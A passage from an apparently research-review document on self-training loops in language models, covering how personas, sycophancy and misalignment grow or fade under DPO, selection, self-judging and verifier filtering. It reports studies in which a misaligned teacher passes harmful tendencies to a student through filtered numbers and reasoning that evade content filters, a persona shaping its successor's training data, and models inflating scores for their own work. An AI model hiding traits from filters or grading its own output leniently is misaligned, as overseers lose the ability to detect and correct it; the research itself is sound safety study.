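| Proskurina and colleagues | 0.5 billion | Present after pre-training | About 28,000 |
| Maiya and colleagues | 4 to 8 billion | Seeded | 12,000, one generation only |

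Model size might explain why two studies found growing bias, but nobody has tested this by running the same trait through the same loop in models of very different sizes. Those two studies used the smallest models, which may reproduce their data less accurately and fall back on crude associations. However, in Roe and colleagues' experiments, hopelessness and sycophancy rose in much the same patchy way in models with 4 billion and 70 billion weights.

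The quantity of data explains why Roe and colleagues' own results varied, since their rises came mostly from small samples, but not why the other studies disagree with them. Wang and colleagues and Proskurina and colleagues used more text per generation than any of the main chat loops, so they should have seen faithful copying if the pattern in those loops held.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a rise. GPT-2's right-leaning share grew by 13.9 points from the first human-trained model to its peak, and the largest final increase in the gender gap was 6.2. Neither would meet a 15-point criterion. The scales are not comparable, but a rule designed to filter out noise in a judge's ratings would also filter out a slow change of this kind.

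The kind of trait probably matters too. A persona such as bliss depends on many features of a text occurring together, and a poor copy loses some of them. A political or gender bias can grow through small shifts in many word choices without making the text less coherent. That would help explain why bias rose in text that still looked normal, while luckiness ended in emojis.

The trait's origin is the most promising explanation. In a restarted loop, imperfect copying pulls a seeded persona back towards the ordinary level, but it has less of this effect on a bias the initial model already has. This pull cannot explain the increases on its own. The ordinary GPT-2 wrote fewer right-leaning articles than the first fine-tuned version, and the ordinary Qwen model had a gender gap of 10.3 points, below the 13.2 at the start of the loop. A return to those levels would have lowered both figures.

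Something must therefore have pushed the biases past their starting levels. For GPT-2, generating text deterministically is enough to explain the increase. Proskurina and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.9, which sharpens the probabilities only slightly, but the effect can accumulate. If each generation of the model learned its data perfectly, a choice the model makes 70 per cent of the time would rise to 72 per cent after one generation and 81 per cent after five. Such sharpening favours the majority choice whether it came from a seed persona or from pre-training.

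Wang and colleagues could have first trained GPT-2, which usually leans right, only on left-leaning articles until most of its output leaned left, and then run the same loop. This would help to separate these possibilities. A growing left-leaning share would suggest that the loop strengthens whichever persona is in the majority, while a return of right-leaning articles would point to the model's original bias.

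## Loops in which preferred outputs are reinforced

A persona can grow steadily when training rewards some answers over others. Such growth was rare when models imitated all their own output. Roe and colleagues found it in loops that used DPO, which trains a model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. But what grows depends on how the answers are chosen, and the choice need not favour the persona that wrote them.

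### Traits that rose under DPO

Roe and colleagues ran these loops on Qwen3-4B with four traits: luckiness, bliss, misanthropy and misalignment. They trained each seed model on 100 pairs, with chosen answers from the seed examples and rejected answers from the ordinary model. In every later generation, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, and training continued from the latest weights. They varied the number of pairs per generation from 40 to 160, and β, the coefficient that keeps a model near its reference, from 0.025 to 0.4.

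The seed training barely moved the scores, so the loops began close to the ordinary model's level. Luckiness and bliss then rose strongly, and in some runs they levelled off at an extreme. Misanthropy rose moderately, and misalignment hardly rose at all. In the main set of luckiness runs, the score rose in every run with 80 or more pairs per generation, whatever the value of β, while amplification was far less reliable in the imitation loops.

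The text also stayed more coherent than in the imitation loops. The judge's coherence scores mostly remained high, except in three luckiness runs that combined many pairs with a low β. Roe and colleagues estimated the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. It rose along with luckiness, which suggests that the model's lucky-sounding text was becoming more varied rather than repeating one pattern. In the three incoherent runs, the branching factor later fell sharply.

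Sentence length did collapse by the fourth generation. One model with a blissful persona comforted a panicking user in repetitive but readable short sentences, such as "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." Roe and colleagues consider this their most worrying setting because the model's character can change a great deal while the model still appears to work.

### Restarting the loop, or removing the preference

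When every generation started again from the initial model, luckiness and misanthropy stayed close to their original levels. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large set of pairs in each generation, and even there luckiness stopped rising after the second generation. Much higher learning rates mostly produced incoherent models.

Carrying the weights forward is not enough to cause the growth either. Roe and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B continuously on its own documents, with no rejected examples, and found no significant rise. In continued loops that imitated chat answers, hopelessness rose in 16 of 30 repeats with the original seed model, no more often than in the restarted loops. Reliable growth seems to require both a preference between answers and weights that accumulate its effects.

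### Is the growth built into the set-up?

An obvious objection is that these loops reward a model for differing from the initial model. If the seed model is even slightly luckier than the initial one, every later generation learns from a contrast between luckier and less lucky answers, so a rise in luckiness is unsurprising.

The mathematics of DPO largely supports this. Each generation begins with the model identical to its reference, and at that point the average push on the weights is

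(β / 2) × [average of ∇ log P(chosen) − average of ∇ log P(rejected)]

In a continued loop, the chosen answers come from the model's own distribution, so the first average is zero, just as it is when a model imitates its own unselected output. Roe and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8, so here the average is only approximately zero. Nearly all of the initial push therefore comes from the rejected answers, and it moves the model away from what the initial model would say. In a restarted loop, the contributions of the rejected answers cancel instead, leaving a push towards the predecessor's answers, much as in imitation.

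The same mathematics suggests that restarting is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Suppose two models differ only in how often they give lucky answers, and the predecessor's odds of giving one are twice the initial model's. If DPO ran to its optimum on unlimited pairs, it would raise that ratio to the power 1/β in a restarted loop and 1 + 1/β in a continued one. Even at a β of 0.4, the highest value tested, the ratio of 2 would become 5.7 with a restart and 11.3 without one, so both loops would amplify the trait. The restarted loops probably stayed flat because each generation trained only briefly, usually seeing 40 to 160 pairs once each, and the next restart discarded its progress. A developer who trained each fresh model for longer might see more growth. We can't tell from the runs with higher learning rates, because most of those models no longer wrote sensibly.

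Roe and colleagues also tried taking the rejected answers from the model two generations back. Luckiness again rose reliably, so the growth does not require a fixed contrast with the initial model. But this answers only part of the objection, because the loop still rewards whatever changed most recently. If sentences happened to get shorter in one generation, the next would learn to shorten them further. Starting the same loop from a neutral seed model would help show how much of the rise in luckiness depended on the seed persona.

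The misalignment result shows that the set-up does not necessarily amplify every measured trait. The seed examples and test questions in that experiment covered different subjects, so the loop may have strengthened something the questions did not detect.

The experiment therefore shows that a consistent preference for the newest model's answers can change some traits greatly while leaving the text usable, but not that such a preference would arise. Roe and colleagues meant the preference to represent users who keep favouring the latest model, and they accept that users may stop once a trait becomes extreme.

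### How selection changes a persona's share

Loops in which people choose among a model's outputs are already common. Some image generators offer four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB consists of pictures picked this way. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when each new model trains on outputs chosen like this.

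In their model, a chooser sees K candidates and picks each one with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward, a number for how much the chooser likes it. The next model learns the distribution of the picks perfectly. When K is large,

new share of an output = old share × e^r / (average of e^r over all outputs)

Outputs with above-average values of e^r become more common, and the rest become rarer. The equation has no term for the persona that wrote an output, so a persona becomes more common only if the chooser tends to prefer its outputs.

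Suppose a persona writes 10 per cent of a model's answers, so its odds start at 1 to 9, and the chooser's preference for those answers multiplies the odds by 1.5 each round. After ten rounds, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the persona writes 86.5 per cent of the answers. The table compares this persona with a rarer one that the chooser likes equally well, and with a dominant one whose odds shrink by a factor of 1.5 each round.

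| Round | Liked, starts at 10% | Liked, starts at 1% | Disliked, starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 20.0% | 2.2% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 45.8% | 7.1% | 54.2% |
| 10 | 86.5% | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 97.1% | 0.3% |

The starting share affects how long the change takes but not the final result. If the disliked persona in the last column were the seed persona, it would write nine tenths of the first training set but almost disappear by round 20.

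The favoured persona's share also grows more slowly when the chooser sees fewer candidates. A factor of 1.5 is a mild preference, meaning that the chooser picks the favoured persona's answer over a rival's 60 per cent of the time. With only two candidates, both would often come from the same persona, and choosing between them would not change its share. The persona that starts at 10 per cent would then reach only 43 per cent after ten rounds. Ferbach and colleagues point out that no output's share can grow by more than a factor of K, the number of candidates, in a single round.

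They proved that if the initial model gives some probability to the outputs with the highest reward r, the average value of e^r keeps rising until only those outputs remain, in the same proportions to one another as at the start. Two personas that the chooser likes equally would therefore keep their relative shares. The guaranteed gain in each round is proportional to the variance of e^r, so selection is fast while the outputs' rewards differ and slows as they become similar.

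When a trait varies by degrees, selection shifts it less if the model's answers are less varied. Suppose the gloom scores of a model's answers follow a bell curve with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, and the reward rises by 0.02 for each extra point of gloom. Selection then raises the mean by 2 points a round, which is the variance of 100 multiplied by 0.02. If the standard deviation fell to 5, the variance would fall to 25 and the gain would drop to half a point.

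Ferbach and colleagues also found an exact link to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to get a high reward while penalizing it for moving away from its starting distribution. With many candidates, t rounds of selection give the same result as RLHF with the penalty weighted by 1/t. Each extra round therefore lets the model move further from its starting distribution, even though each round only trains it to imitate the outputs that the chooser picked.

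The experiments used a model that generates small pictures in ten classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. In each round, the model made 50,000 pictures, and a selection rule based on a separate classifier kept 2,500. When the reward was the classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, the model ended up producing almost nothing else. Another test rewarded pictures that the classifier could identify confidently, whatever the class. The class proportions still became increasingly unequal, presumably because the classifier was surer of some classes than of others.

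A judge of text could favour a persona by accident in the same way. If it scored answers only for helpfulness but tended to rate warm ones as more helpful, warm answers would become more common. Answers may have grown longer in Ren and colleagues' DPO loop for a similar reason.

### Preferences that follow the model

People's tastes may change as they read more of a model's output. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) added this to the selection equation. They describe each output by a list of features and users' preferences by a matching list of weights. An output earns more reward the more closely its features match the preferences. After each round, the preferences move a fraction β towards the average features of the new model's outputs. (This β is a speed of change and has no connection with the one in DPO.)

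If each model trains only on the users' picks, every possible output is a potential end point, at which the model produces nothing else and the users' tastes match it exactly. Wei and colleagues proved a "winner lock-in" theorem about when the loop will reach a particular one. Let γ be the smallest margin by which output x beats any rival once preferences match x. Lock-in on x is certain if

- the distance between the initial preferences and the features of x is at most γ/4, and
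- all other outputs together have a share of at most ε, where ε is smaller than 1/2, γ/8 and 1 − λ.

Here λ is a number below 1 that limits how much of its share, relative to x's, a rival can keep in one round. The rivals' combined share then shrinks each round to at most λ/(1 − ε) times its previous value.

Wei and colleagues summarise this result by saying that any output with a sufficient initial advantage eventually dominates, but the theorem requires a very large advantage. If the features of different outputs have nothing in common, γ is 1, so x must already account for more than 87.5 per cent of the output. The theorem therefore does not cover a persona that starts with a modest lead, although lock-in could well happen from a much smaller share, because the conditions are sufficient and may not be necessary.

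The equations allow a modest lead to grow. Suppose users start with no preference between a gloomy persona at 60 per cent and a cheerful one at 40, and their tastes move 30 per cent of the way towards the model's output in each round. Because they see more gloom than cheer, they develop a slight taste for gloom and begin to pick it more often. With many candidates and the choice sharpness that Wei and colleagues used, the gloomy share rises from 60 per cent to 67 in the second round, 81 in the third and 94 in the fourth. In this case the loop amplifies the persona that generated most of the data, because the users had no initial preference and took one from the model. A seed persona that began at 40 per cent would lose share by the same process.

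The experiments did not test that case, because the simulated users always began with a strong preference. One image model started with about 10 per cent of its pictures in each of ten classes. When users wanted aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes passed 95 per cent within 20 rounds, and when they wanted cats, the model moved towards cats. Preferences moved by only 1 per cent a round, so about 82 per cent of the original preference remained at the end. The initial preference therefore determined which class the model moved towards, much as a fixed judge would have done. When preferences moved by 30 per cent a round, they first shifted towards the mixture of all ten classes, and aeroplanes took over more slowly.

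Wei and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-2 and news stories on four topics. In each round the model wrote 5,000 texts and trained on the 2,500 that simulated users picked. When the users preferred sport, its share rose above 90 per cent by the tenth round, and a preference for science and technology had a similar effect. The model produced the topics unevenly even when it trained only on an equal mix of real stories, and the shares fluctuated from round to round, but selection was strong enough to outweigh this. Mixing in enough real data prevented lock-in.

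### A model that judges its own work

A developer can also use fewer human judges by having the model choose among its own answers. The judge then changes with every update, and it might prefer text that resembles its own. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) examined this kind of self-assessment in six models, including GPT-4, Gemini and LLaMA2, without changing any weights. Each model wrote an answer, then criticised and revised it for up to ten rounds, keeping a revision only if it gave the new version a better score than the old one.

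One task was translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. Scores ranged from −25 to 0 (a perfect translation). The researchers defined self-bias as the average amount by which a model's score for its own work exceeded the true score. They mostly estimated the true score with an automatic measure, but a graduate student also marked 50 Yoruba examples for each of three models, before and after the revisions.

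| Model | Self-bias before revision | Self-bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |

The human marks showed no measurable improvement in the translations, even though the models scored their own translations higher with revision. In one example, the Yoruba sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic. GPT-4 first translated this as four rats that had developed diabetes, and scored its translation −11, the same as the human marker. Two revisions later, the translation still referred to the rats, and "added" had become "elaborated". The human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now gave the translation a perfect 0.

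Part of this growth follows from the rule for keeping revisions. Any judge makes random errors, and a revision is more likely to be kept if the error raises its score. The scores of the kept texts would therefore rise faster than their quality even if the judge had no preference for its own work. The rule can't explain the gap before the first revision, but that gap could come from leniency towards translations in general. Having each model also score the others' translations would separate leniency from self-preference. Xu and colleagues did find that larger models and accurate outside feedback reduced the bias.

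If a model trained on the answers it rated highest, the selection equation would apply with the model's own ratings as the reward r. This would not necessarily amplify the persona that wrote most of the answers. Suppose the model rates each answer by the logarithm of its probability. Selection then squares every answer's probability and rescales the results, which sharpens the distribution as much as sampling whole answers at a temperature of 0.5.

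This rule favours a persona that repeats a few replies, even over a more common persona with more varied replies. For example, a gloomy persona might write 30 per cent of the answers using 10 stock replies, while a cheerful persona writes 70 per cent using 100 replies. If each persona uses its replies equally often, each gloomy reply has a probability of 3 per cent and each cheerful one 0.7 per cent. After one round of squaring, the gloomy persona writes 65 per cent of the answers, and after two it writes 97 per cent.

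A written standard might limit this kind of feedback. Claude, for example, ranks responses using Anthropic's constitution, which stays the same from one update to the next unless Anthropic revises it. But a model whose character has changed might interpret the same words differently.

### A persona that chooses its successor's training data

The selector's preferences match the persona's most closely when a model in character decides what its successor should learn. Researchers tried this with an "awakened" persona, found in online communities, that describes itself in terms of recursion and becoming. They first fine-tuned GPT-4o until it took on the persona readily. In character, the model then described the kinds of users, topics and behaviour that a successor's training conversations should include. A Claude model helped turn the description into conversations, and the researchers trained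 a fresh copy of GPT-4o on them.

The persona survived the transfer. When both models had a prompt describing it, the original could not reliably tell the copy's answers from its own. But the original also tended to mistake ordinary GPT-4o's answers for its own when that model had the same prompt, so the prompt evidently accounted for much of the similarity. Without a prompt, the copy still rated the persona's identity more favourably than ordinary GPT-4o did.

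This is evidence of replication, not amplification, because the copy only matched its original and a single generation can't reveal a trend. A longer loop might still amplify the persona. In an early version of the recognition test, the original often preferred an exaggerated imitation to its own answers, and the researchers had to warn it against caricature. If the same preference guided the choice of training data in every generation, each successor could be a little more extreme than the last.

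Selection strengthens whatever the selector rewards, so it amplifies the generating persona only when the selector prefers that persona. A sycophantic seed model and users who enjoy agreement would both push the loop towards sycophancy. A seed model that expresses hopelessness would probably stop doing so if its users wanted practical advice. Roe and colleagues advise developers who repeatedly update a model on user feedback to track undesirable traits that people tend to rate highly, such as exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging. Such a trait can spread even if nobody seeds it. At the rate in the table above, a trait that appears in 1 per cent of answers would appear in 97 per cent after 20 rounds.

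## What verifier filtering removes and what it lets through

A verifier, such as an answer key or a unit test, checks whether an output is correct. In the simplest loop, a model attempts each problem several times. The experimenter discards the failed attempts, trains the next model on the rest, and has that model attempt the problems again.

The main reason to expect a verifier to keep behaviour stable is that its answer key stays the same however much the model changes. By contrast, people who read gloomy text for months may come to like it, and a model that grades its own work may become more lenient. The verifier also blocks some of the extremes that unfiltered loops reached, such as the lucky model's strings of emojis, which would fail any arithmetic test.

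Verifier filtering removes the persona's effects only where they make an answer incorrect. A program can pass all its tests while its comments flatter the user, and a valid proof can be written in a gloomy tone. The next model then learns to imitate the flattery or gloom along with the correct answer.

### Two personas and one answer key

Suppose a seed persona writes 800 of a model's 1,000 answers and a rival persona writes the other 200. If the seed persona solves 60 per cent of the problems and the rival 50 per cent, the verifier keeps 480 answers from the first and 100 from the second. The seed persona's share rises from 80 to 82.8 per cent. In general,

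new odds = old odds × (accuracy of the first persona / accuracy of the second)

so here each round multiplies the odds by 60/50, or 1.2. The table assumes that every model learns its filtered data perfectly and that the accuracies never change.

| Round | Seed solves 60%, rival 50% | Both solve the same share | Seed solves 50%, rival 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 82.8% | 80.0% | 76.9% |
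| 5 | 90.9% | 80.0% | 61.6% |
| 10 | 96.1% | 80.0% | 39.2% |
| 20 | 99.4% | 80.0% | 9.4% |

Verifier filtering changes each persona's share of the data in the same way as selection by taste, except that it selects for accuracy instead of popularity. The seed persona's share grows only if that persona is better at the task than the others.

Each round multiplies the odds between the two personas by the ratio of their accuracies, so the difficulty of the problems has a large effect. The odds change by about 1 per cent a round on easy problems that the personas solve 98 and 97 per cent of the time, but they double on very hard problems that the personas solve 2 and 1 per cent of the time. Selection between personas should therefore weaken as a model masters its problems, unless the developer keeps adding harder ones.

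When the accuracies are equal, the verifier has no effect on the mixture, but other factors can still change it. Sampling noise can shift it, a low temperature can sharpen it, and a restart can pull a seeded persona back towards the initial model's level. A trait may also affect accuracy only when it is extreme, for example if severe gloom leads the model to abandon hard problems. The verifier would then limit how gloomy the model becomes but would not stop the gloom from rising to that limit.

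### Errors that the verifier misses

Real verifiers make mistakes that can favor a persona. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) analyses a loop in which a student model answers questions, a verifier accepts or rejects each answer, and a teacher model replaces the rejected ones. It defines the blind-spot rate as the fraction of the student's errors that the verifier accepts. Training depends only on the verifier's decisions, so an accepted error counts the same as a correct answer. Over time, the loop removes the errors that the verifier can detect and keeps the rest.

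The share of a persona's answers that pass is

accuracy + blind-spot rate × (1 − accuracy)

Suppose a cautious persona solves 60 per cent of the problems and the verifier accepts 10 per cent of its errors. A confident persona solves 50 per cent, but its errors are more plausible and the verifier accepts 40 per cent of them. The cautious persona's pass rate is 64 per cent and the confident persona's is 70 per cent. If both start with equal shares of the data, the confident persona would write 71 per cent of the answers after ten rounds, even though it is wrong more often. A model that judges answers seems more vulnerable to this problem than a unit test, because a confident tone cannot change the output of a program.

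*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) points out that checking only the final answer can also let through solutions with arithmetic slips or inconsistent steps that happen to cancel out. It proposes checking the reasoning as well before a solution enters the training set. This would work against a careless persona, but it wouldn't remove a sycophantic remark between two valid steps.

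### Ten generations under three filters

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, compared a quality filter with a random one. They ran restarted loops of ten generations on two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. In each generation, the model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts. One version of the loop kept them all, another kept a random 70 per cent, and a third kept the 70 per cent that a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, scored highest. The scores were based on whether a reader could answer questions from the passage, whether its statements were consistent and whether a summary preserved its meaning. Guo and colleagues ran each version five times.

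Their main measure was compositionality, the extent to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures. "The nurse sent a card to her brother" and "The boy threw a ball to the dog" both describe someone transferring something to a recipient, and both use the same grammatical pattern. The researchers correlated differences in meaning with differences in form across many pairs of sentences. They also tested the models on COGS, a benchmark that requires them to interpret new combinations of familiar words and structures. The table gives the results for LLaMA-2.

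| Measure | Start | Generation 10, no filter | Generation 10, random filter | Generation 10, quality filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositionality | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| COGS accuracy | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Regularity of English verbs | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Variety of sentence constructions, in bits | – | 3.14 | 3.21 | 4.28 |

Without a filter, compositionality rose to 0.47 in the third generation and then fell. Random filtering made almost no difference, so the benefit of the quality filter did not come from training on less text. The result also held when Guo and colleagues replaced the scorer with Flan-T5-XL, a model from a different family, and compositionality ended at 0.47.

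The quality filter slowed some changes without stopping them. Verbs still became more regular, but much more slowly than in the unfiltered loop, where the models were writing forms such as "wringed" for "wrung" by the third generation. Compositionality ended above both its starting level and the 0.43 average for human-written text. The filter favoured text that was easy to interpret, and the language moved somewhat in that direction.

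The fixed pass rate may have weakened the filter. The scorer was the same in every generation, but it always passed the best 70 per cent of passages, however good or bad the batch was. If all the passages deteriorated together, the filter would still remove the worst, but the standard for passing would fall. Filtering with an answer key avoids this problem because it can reject a whole batch.

These experiments measured the structure of language and did not score the passages for character traits such as gloom or flattery. They show that, over ten generations, a filter can preserve a feature that its test depends on. The filter would preserve a persona in the same way only if the persona made the passages easier to understand.

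Nakamura and colleagues filtered texts by the current model's own perplexity, a standard that does change with the model, and got poorer results. They tested this filter for one generation of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, whose average benchmark score was 59.9 before training and 59.5 after training on unfiltered text. The score was 59.8 after training on the most predictable third of the texts, 59.9 after the middle third and 59.5 after the least predictable third. Perplexity on the original training corpus worsened slightly more with each filter than without one.

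Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement probably relies on knowledge that people add from outside the loop. One generation with a single kind of filter is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but the claim fits this case because a model's own perplexity contains no outside information about whether a text is true or useful.

### Reinforcement learning that settles on one format

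*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) studied what a verifier does to a mixture of styles. The researchers trained small models from scratch so they would know exactly which styles the models had seen. The training data included three sets of solved math problems, each with its own format. TinyGSM solutions are short Python functions, OpenMathInstruct1 solutions place code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 solutions use ordinary sentences. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on school math problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for any other.

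The reward did not depend on format, but the models quickly converged on one format and almost stopped using the others. In a model with 150 million parameters, TinyGSM code became the dominant format during the first pass through the problems, when accuracy also rose most. The model's answers also became less varied, and by the end of training it had become slightly less likely to solve a problem at least once in 64 attempts, even though its typical answer was better.

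The winning format was usually the one that was most accurate at the start, as the two-persona calculation predicts. In one case, the TinyGSM format won even though only 28 per cent of the model's answers initially used it, while 62 per cent used the OpenMathInstruct1 format.

Two other results do not fit the simple calculation. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 text in the pre-training data, the initial mixture of formats stayed about the same and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate. Yet the OpenMathInstruct1 format became dominant, and overall accuracy fell. In the second result, a model with 1 billion parameters ended up answering in ordinary sentences, although this was initially its rarest format and TinyGSM was more accurate. The calculation treats each format's accuracy as fixed, but training can improve one format faster than another. That could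 explain the second result, since the larger model was more accurate after training than the small one. It explains the first result less convincingly, which Zhao and colleagues consider a failure of the training method.

Even details with no bearing on correctness became uniform. The only example solutions in one model's training data came from TinyGSM, and they put either single or double quotation marks around the problem description. During reinforcement learning, the model's outputs converged on one kind. The choice could not have affected the verifier's judgment, so that kind may have spread by chance or because it happened to accompany better solutions. A persona's verbal habits could spread in the same way.

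Zhao and colleagues saw much less change with expert iteration. In each round, the model wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the initial model on the distinct correct ones. After three rounds, the small models had shifted only modestly towards TinyGSM. The researchers suspect that returning to the initial model each time slowed the change.

Suppose, for example, that the initial model uses two formats equally often, filtering multiplies the odds of the better one by 1.2, and each round of training moves a fresh copy of the initial model nine tenths of the way from its original share to the share in the data. The better format then levels off at about 77 per cent. If each round instead continued training the previous round's model, the same advantage would bring the better format ever closer to 100 per cent.

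These models were tiny, and a format for mathematics answers is much simpler than a persona, but the experiments show that a model's style can change a lot even when the test of correctness stays fixed. The style that became more common came from pre-training, and it usually spread because it helped the model pass the test.

### A trait carried by numbers

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) found that an unwanted trait can reach the next model even when a developer adds a content filter that passes only correct answers with no sign of the trait. The researchers gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, through a prompt or fine-tuning. The teacher then continued lists of numbers, and a filter discarded any output that was not in a strict numerical format. After training on the remaining numbers, a fresh copy of the initial model also showed a stronger preference for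 owls.

In experiments with GPT-4.1, the student mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, against 12 per cent for a student whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The trait also passed through computer code. In another test, number sequences from a misaligned teacher passed on its tendency to give harmful answers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

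The experiment closest to a verifier-filtered loop used solutions to mathematics problems. Cloud and colleagues had a misaligned teacher write out its reasoning, then kept only solutions that reached the correct answer and whose reasoning showed no sign of misalignment. Despite both filters, the student became misaligned, while students of ordinary teachers did not.

The researchers also could not reliably detect the trait, either by reading many examples themselves or by asking language models to classify them. They concluded that statistical patterns unrelated to the meaning of the text carry the trait.

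Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, identified one such pattern in Pythia, a family of small open models. They counted how often a biased teacher began its lists with each number, then built artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. Students trained on these lists acquired 40 to 92 per cent as much of the preference as students trained on the teacher's real lists. In OLMo models with 1 billion parameters, the figure was only 5 to 36 per cent, so something else must have carried most of the signal. A filter could correct number frequencies if its designer knew to look for them, but ordinary prose has far more patterns to check.

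### Why the shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain these results. If a student starts from the same initial weights as its teacher, one sufficiently small step of training on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever those outputs are about.

The idea is easiest to see for a student that reduces the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's. Let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the shared initial model into the teacher, and let J be the matrix of how strongly each output responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the initial model's by approximately JΔ, and the student's training step points in the direction JᵀJΔ. The amount of movement along Δ is proportional to

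Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

This is a squared length, so it cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on its outputs for the training prompts. If a small training step gave the teacher a preference for owls, Δ is the direction that strengthens that preference fastest, and a student that moves along Δ acquires some of it too. If the student started from a different initial model than the teacher, the same outputs would depend on different weights, and training on them would not be guaranteed to move the student toward the preference.

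The theorem covers only a single small step, whereas real students take many steps on sampled and filtered text. It also gives the direction in which the student moves but not how far, so the student might move only slightly.

Experiments mostly confirm that a shared starting model matters. Cloud and colleagues found that training on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano passed a preference to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that three animal preferences did not transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier model.

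Tang and colleagues found transfer between Pythia models with different initial weights, so shared weights are not strictly necessary, but the transfer was far weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students had a stronger preference than every control student, and their median gain in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both initial weights and pre-training data order, 19 per cent exceeded every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

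A restarted self-training loop is well suited to this kind of transfer because every teacher and student comes from the same initial model. A continued loop doesn't need the transfer, because the student starts with the teacher's weights and so already has the trait. Filtering the data does not select against a trait that doesn't affect which answers pass.

### Whether a student can exceed its teacher

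Getting past a filter is only transmission, unless students come to show the trait more strongly than their teachers did.

The simplified version of the theorem suggests a limit. If the student trains until it matches the teacher's outputs, it acquires only the part of Δ that affects those outputs. Call that part PΔ. The student's gain in the trait, as a fraction of the teacher's gain, is then

|PΔ|² / |Δ|²

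which is at most 1. The student can equal its teacher but not surpass it. This holds only for small changes, so it is a reason to expect weakening in practice and not a proof of it.

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) altered two teacher models to different degrees, trained student models on harmless data from them, and tested the students with harmful requests. The transfer ratio, which compares the student's change with the teacher's, was 0.25 to 0.32 for Llama-2 once the alteration was strong enough, and reached 0.61 for Qwen2.5.

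Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, repeated the process for ten generations. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to favour owls and used each as the first teacher in a restarted loop. Every generation produced 30,000 number lists, and a filter removed any list that contained words. The researchers tested each model on 20 questions that asked it to choose an animal. All three original teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The average share of answers mentioning owls fell to 55.6 per cent in the first generation and 21.1 per cent in the tenth. The ordinary model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

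A first student cannot exceed a teacher that already mentions owls every time. Later students had room to exceed theirs, but the preference still declined overall. Vo and colleagues also measured how far each model's internal activations had moved in the direction of the teachers that preferred owls. This measure had no upper limit, and it also fell to about 58 per cent of the teacher's value by the tenth generation in the layer they mainly used.

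These loops may overstate how long such a trait usually lasts, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers for having most of their lists pass the filter. Among eight teachers that all mentioned owls in every answer, the share of lists that passed ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent. One teacher answered mostly in words, so its student had little to train on and the trait disappeared. A content filter can therefore stop a trait by removing nearly all the data, but a developer would not want to rely on that.

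The owl count could also miss part of what the students learned. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) report that students sometimes develop preferences similar but not identical to the teacher's. A switch from owls to hawks would look like decay in the test used by Vo and colleagues. Their results also depended heavily on the system prompt. When they removed the default prompt used in training, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls altogether, but their activations still pointed in the teachers' direction on every question. Adding a student's internal shift to the ordinary model made it mention owls even without the prompt. A developer who tested the students only without the prompt would have concluded that the trait was gone.

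## How KL penalties and human data hold behaviour in place

Checking answers against a key can remove wrong ones, but correct answers can still pass flattery or gloom on to the next generation of the model. Two common ways to limit such changes, whatever their cause, are to penalise a model for moving away from a reference model and to mix human-written text into every training set. Both methods rely on something outside the self-training loop, and both weaken if it changes along with the model.

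### Fixed and moving references

A KL penalty measures how far a model has moved by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference. This is the average, over responses that the new model writes, of

log (probability under the new model / probability under the reference)

The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the new model favours responses that the reference would rarely give. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence, so a higher β keeps the model closer to the reference. The best possible model under this rule is

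new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β)

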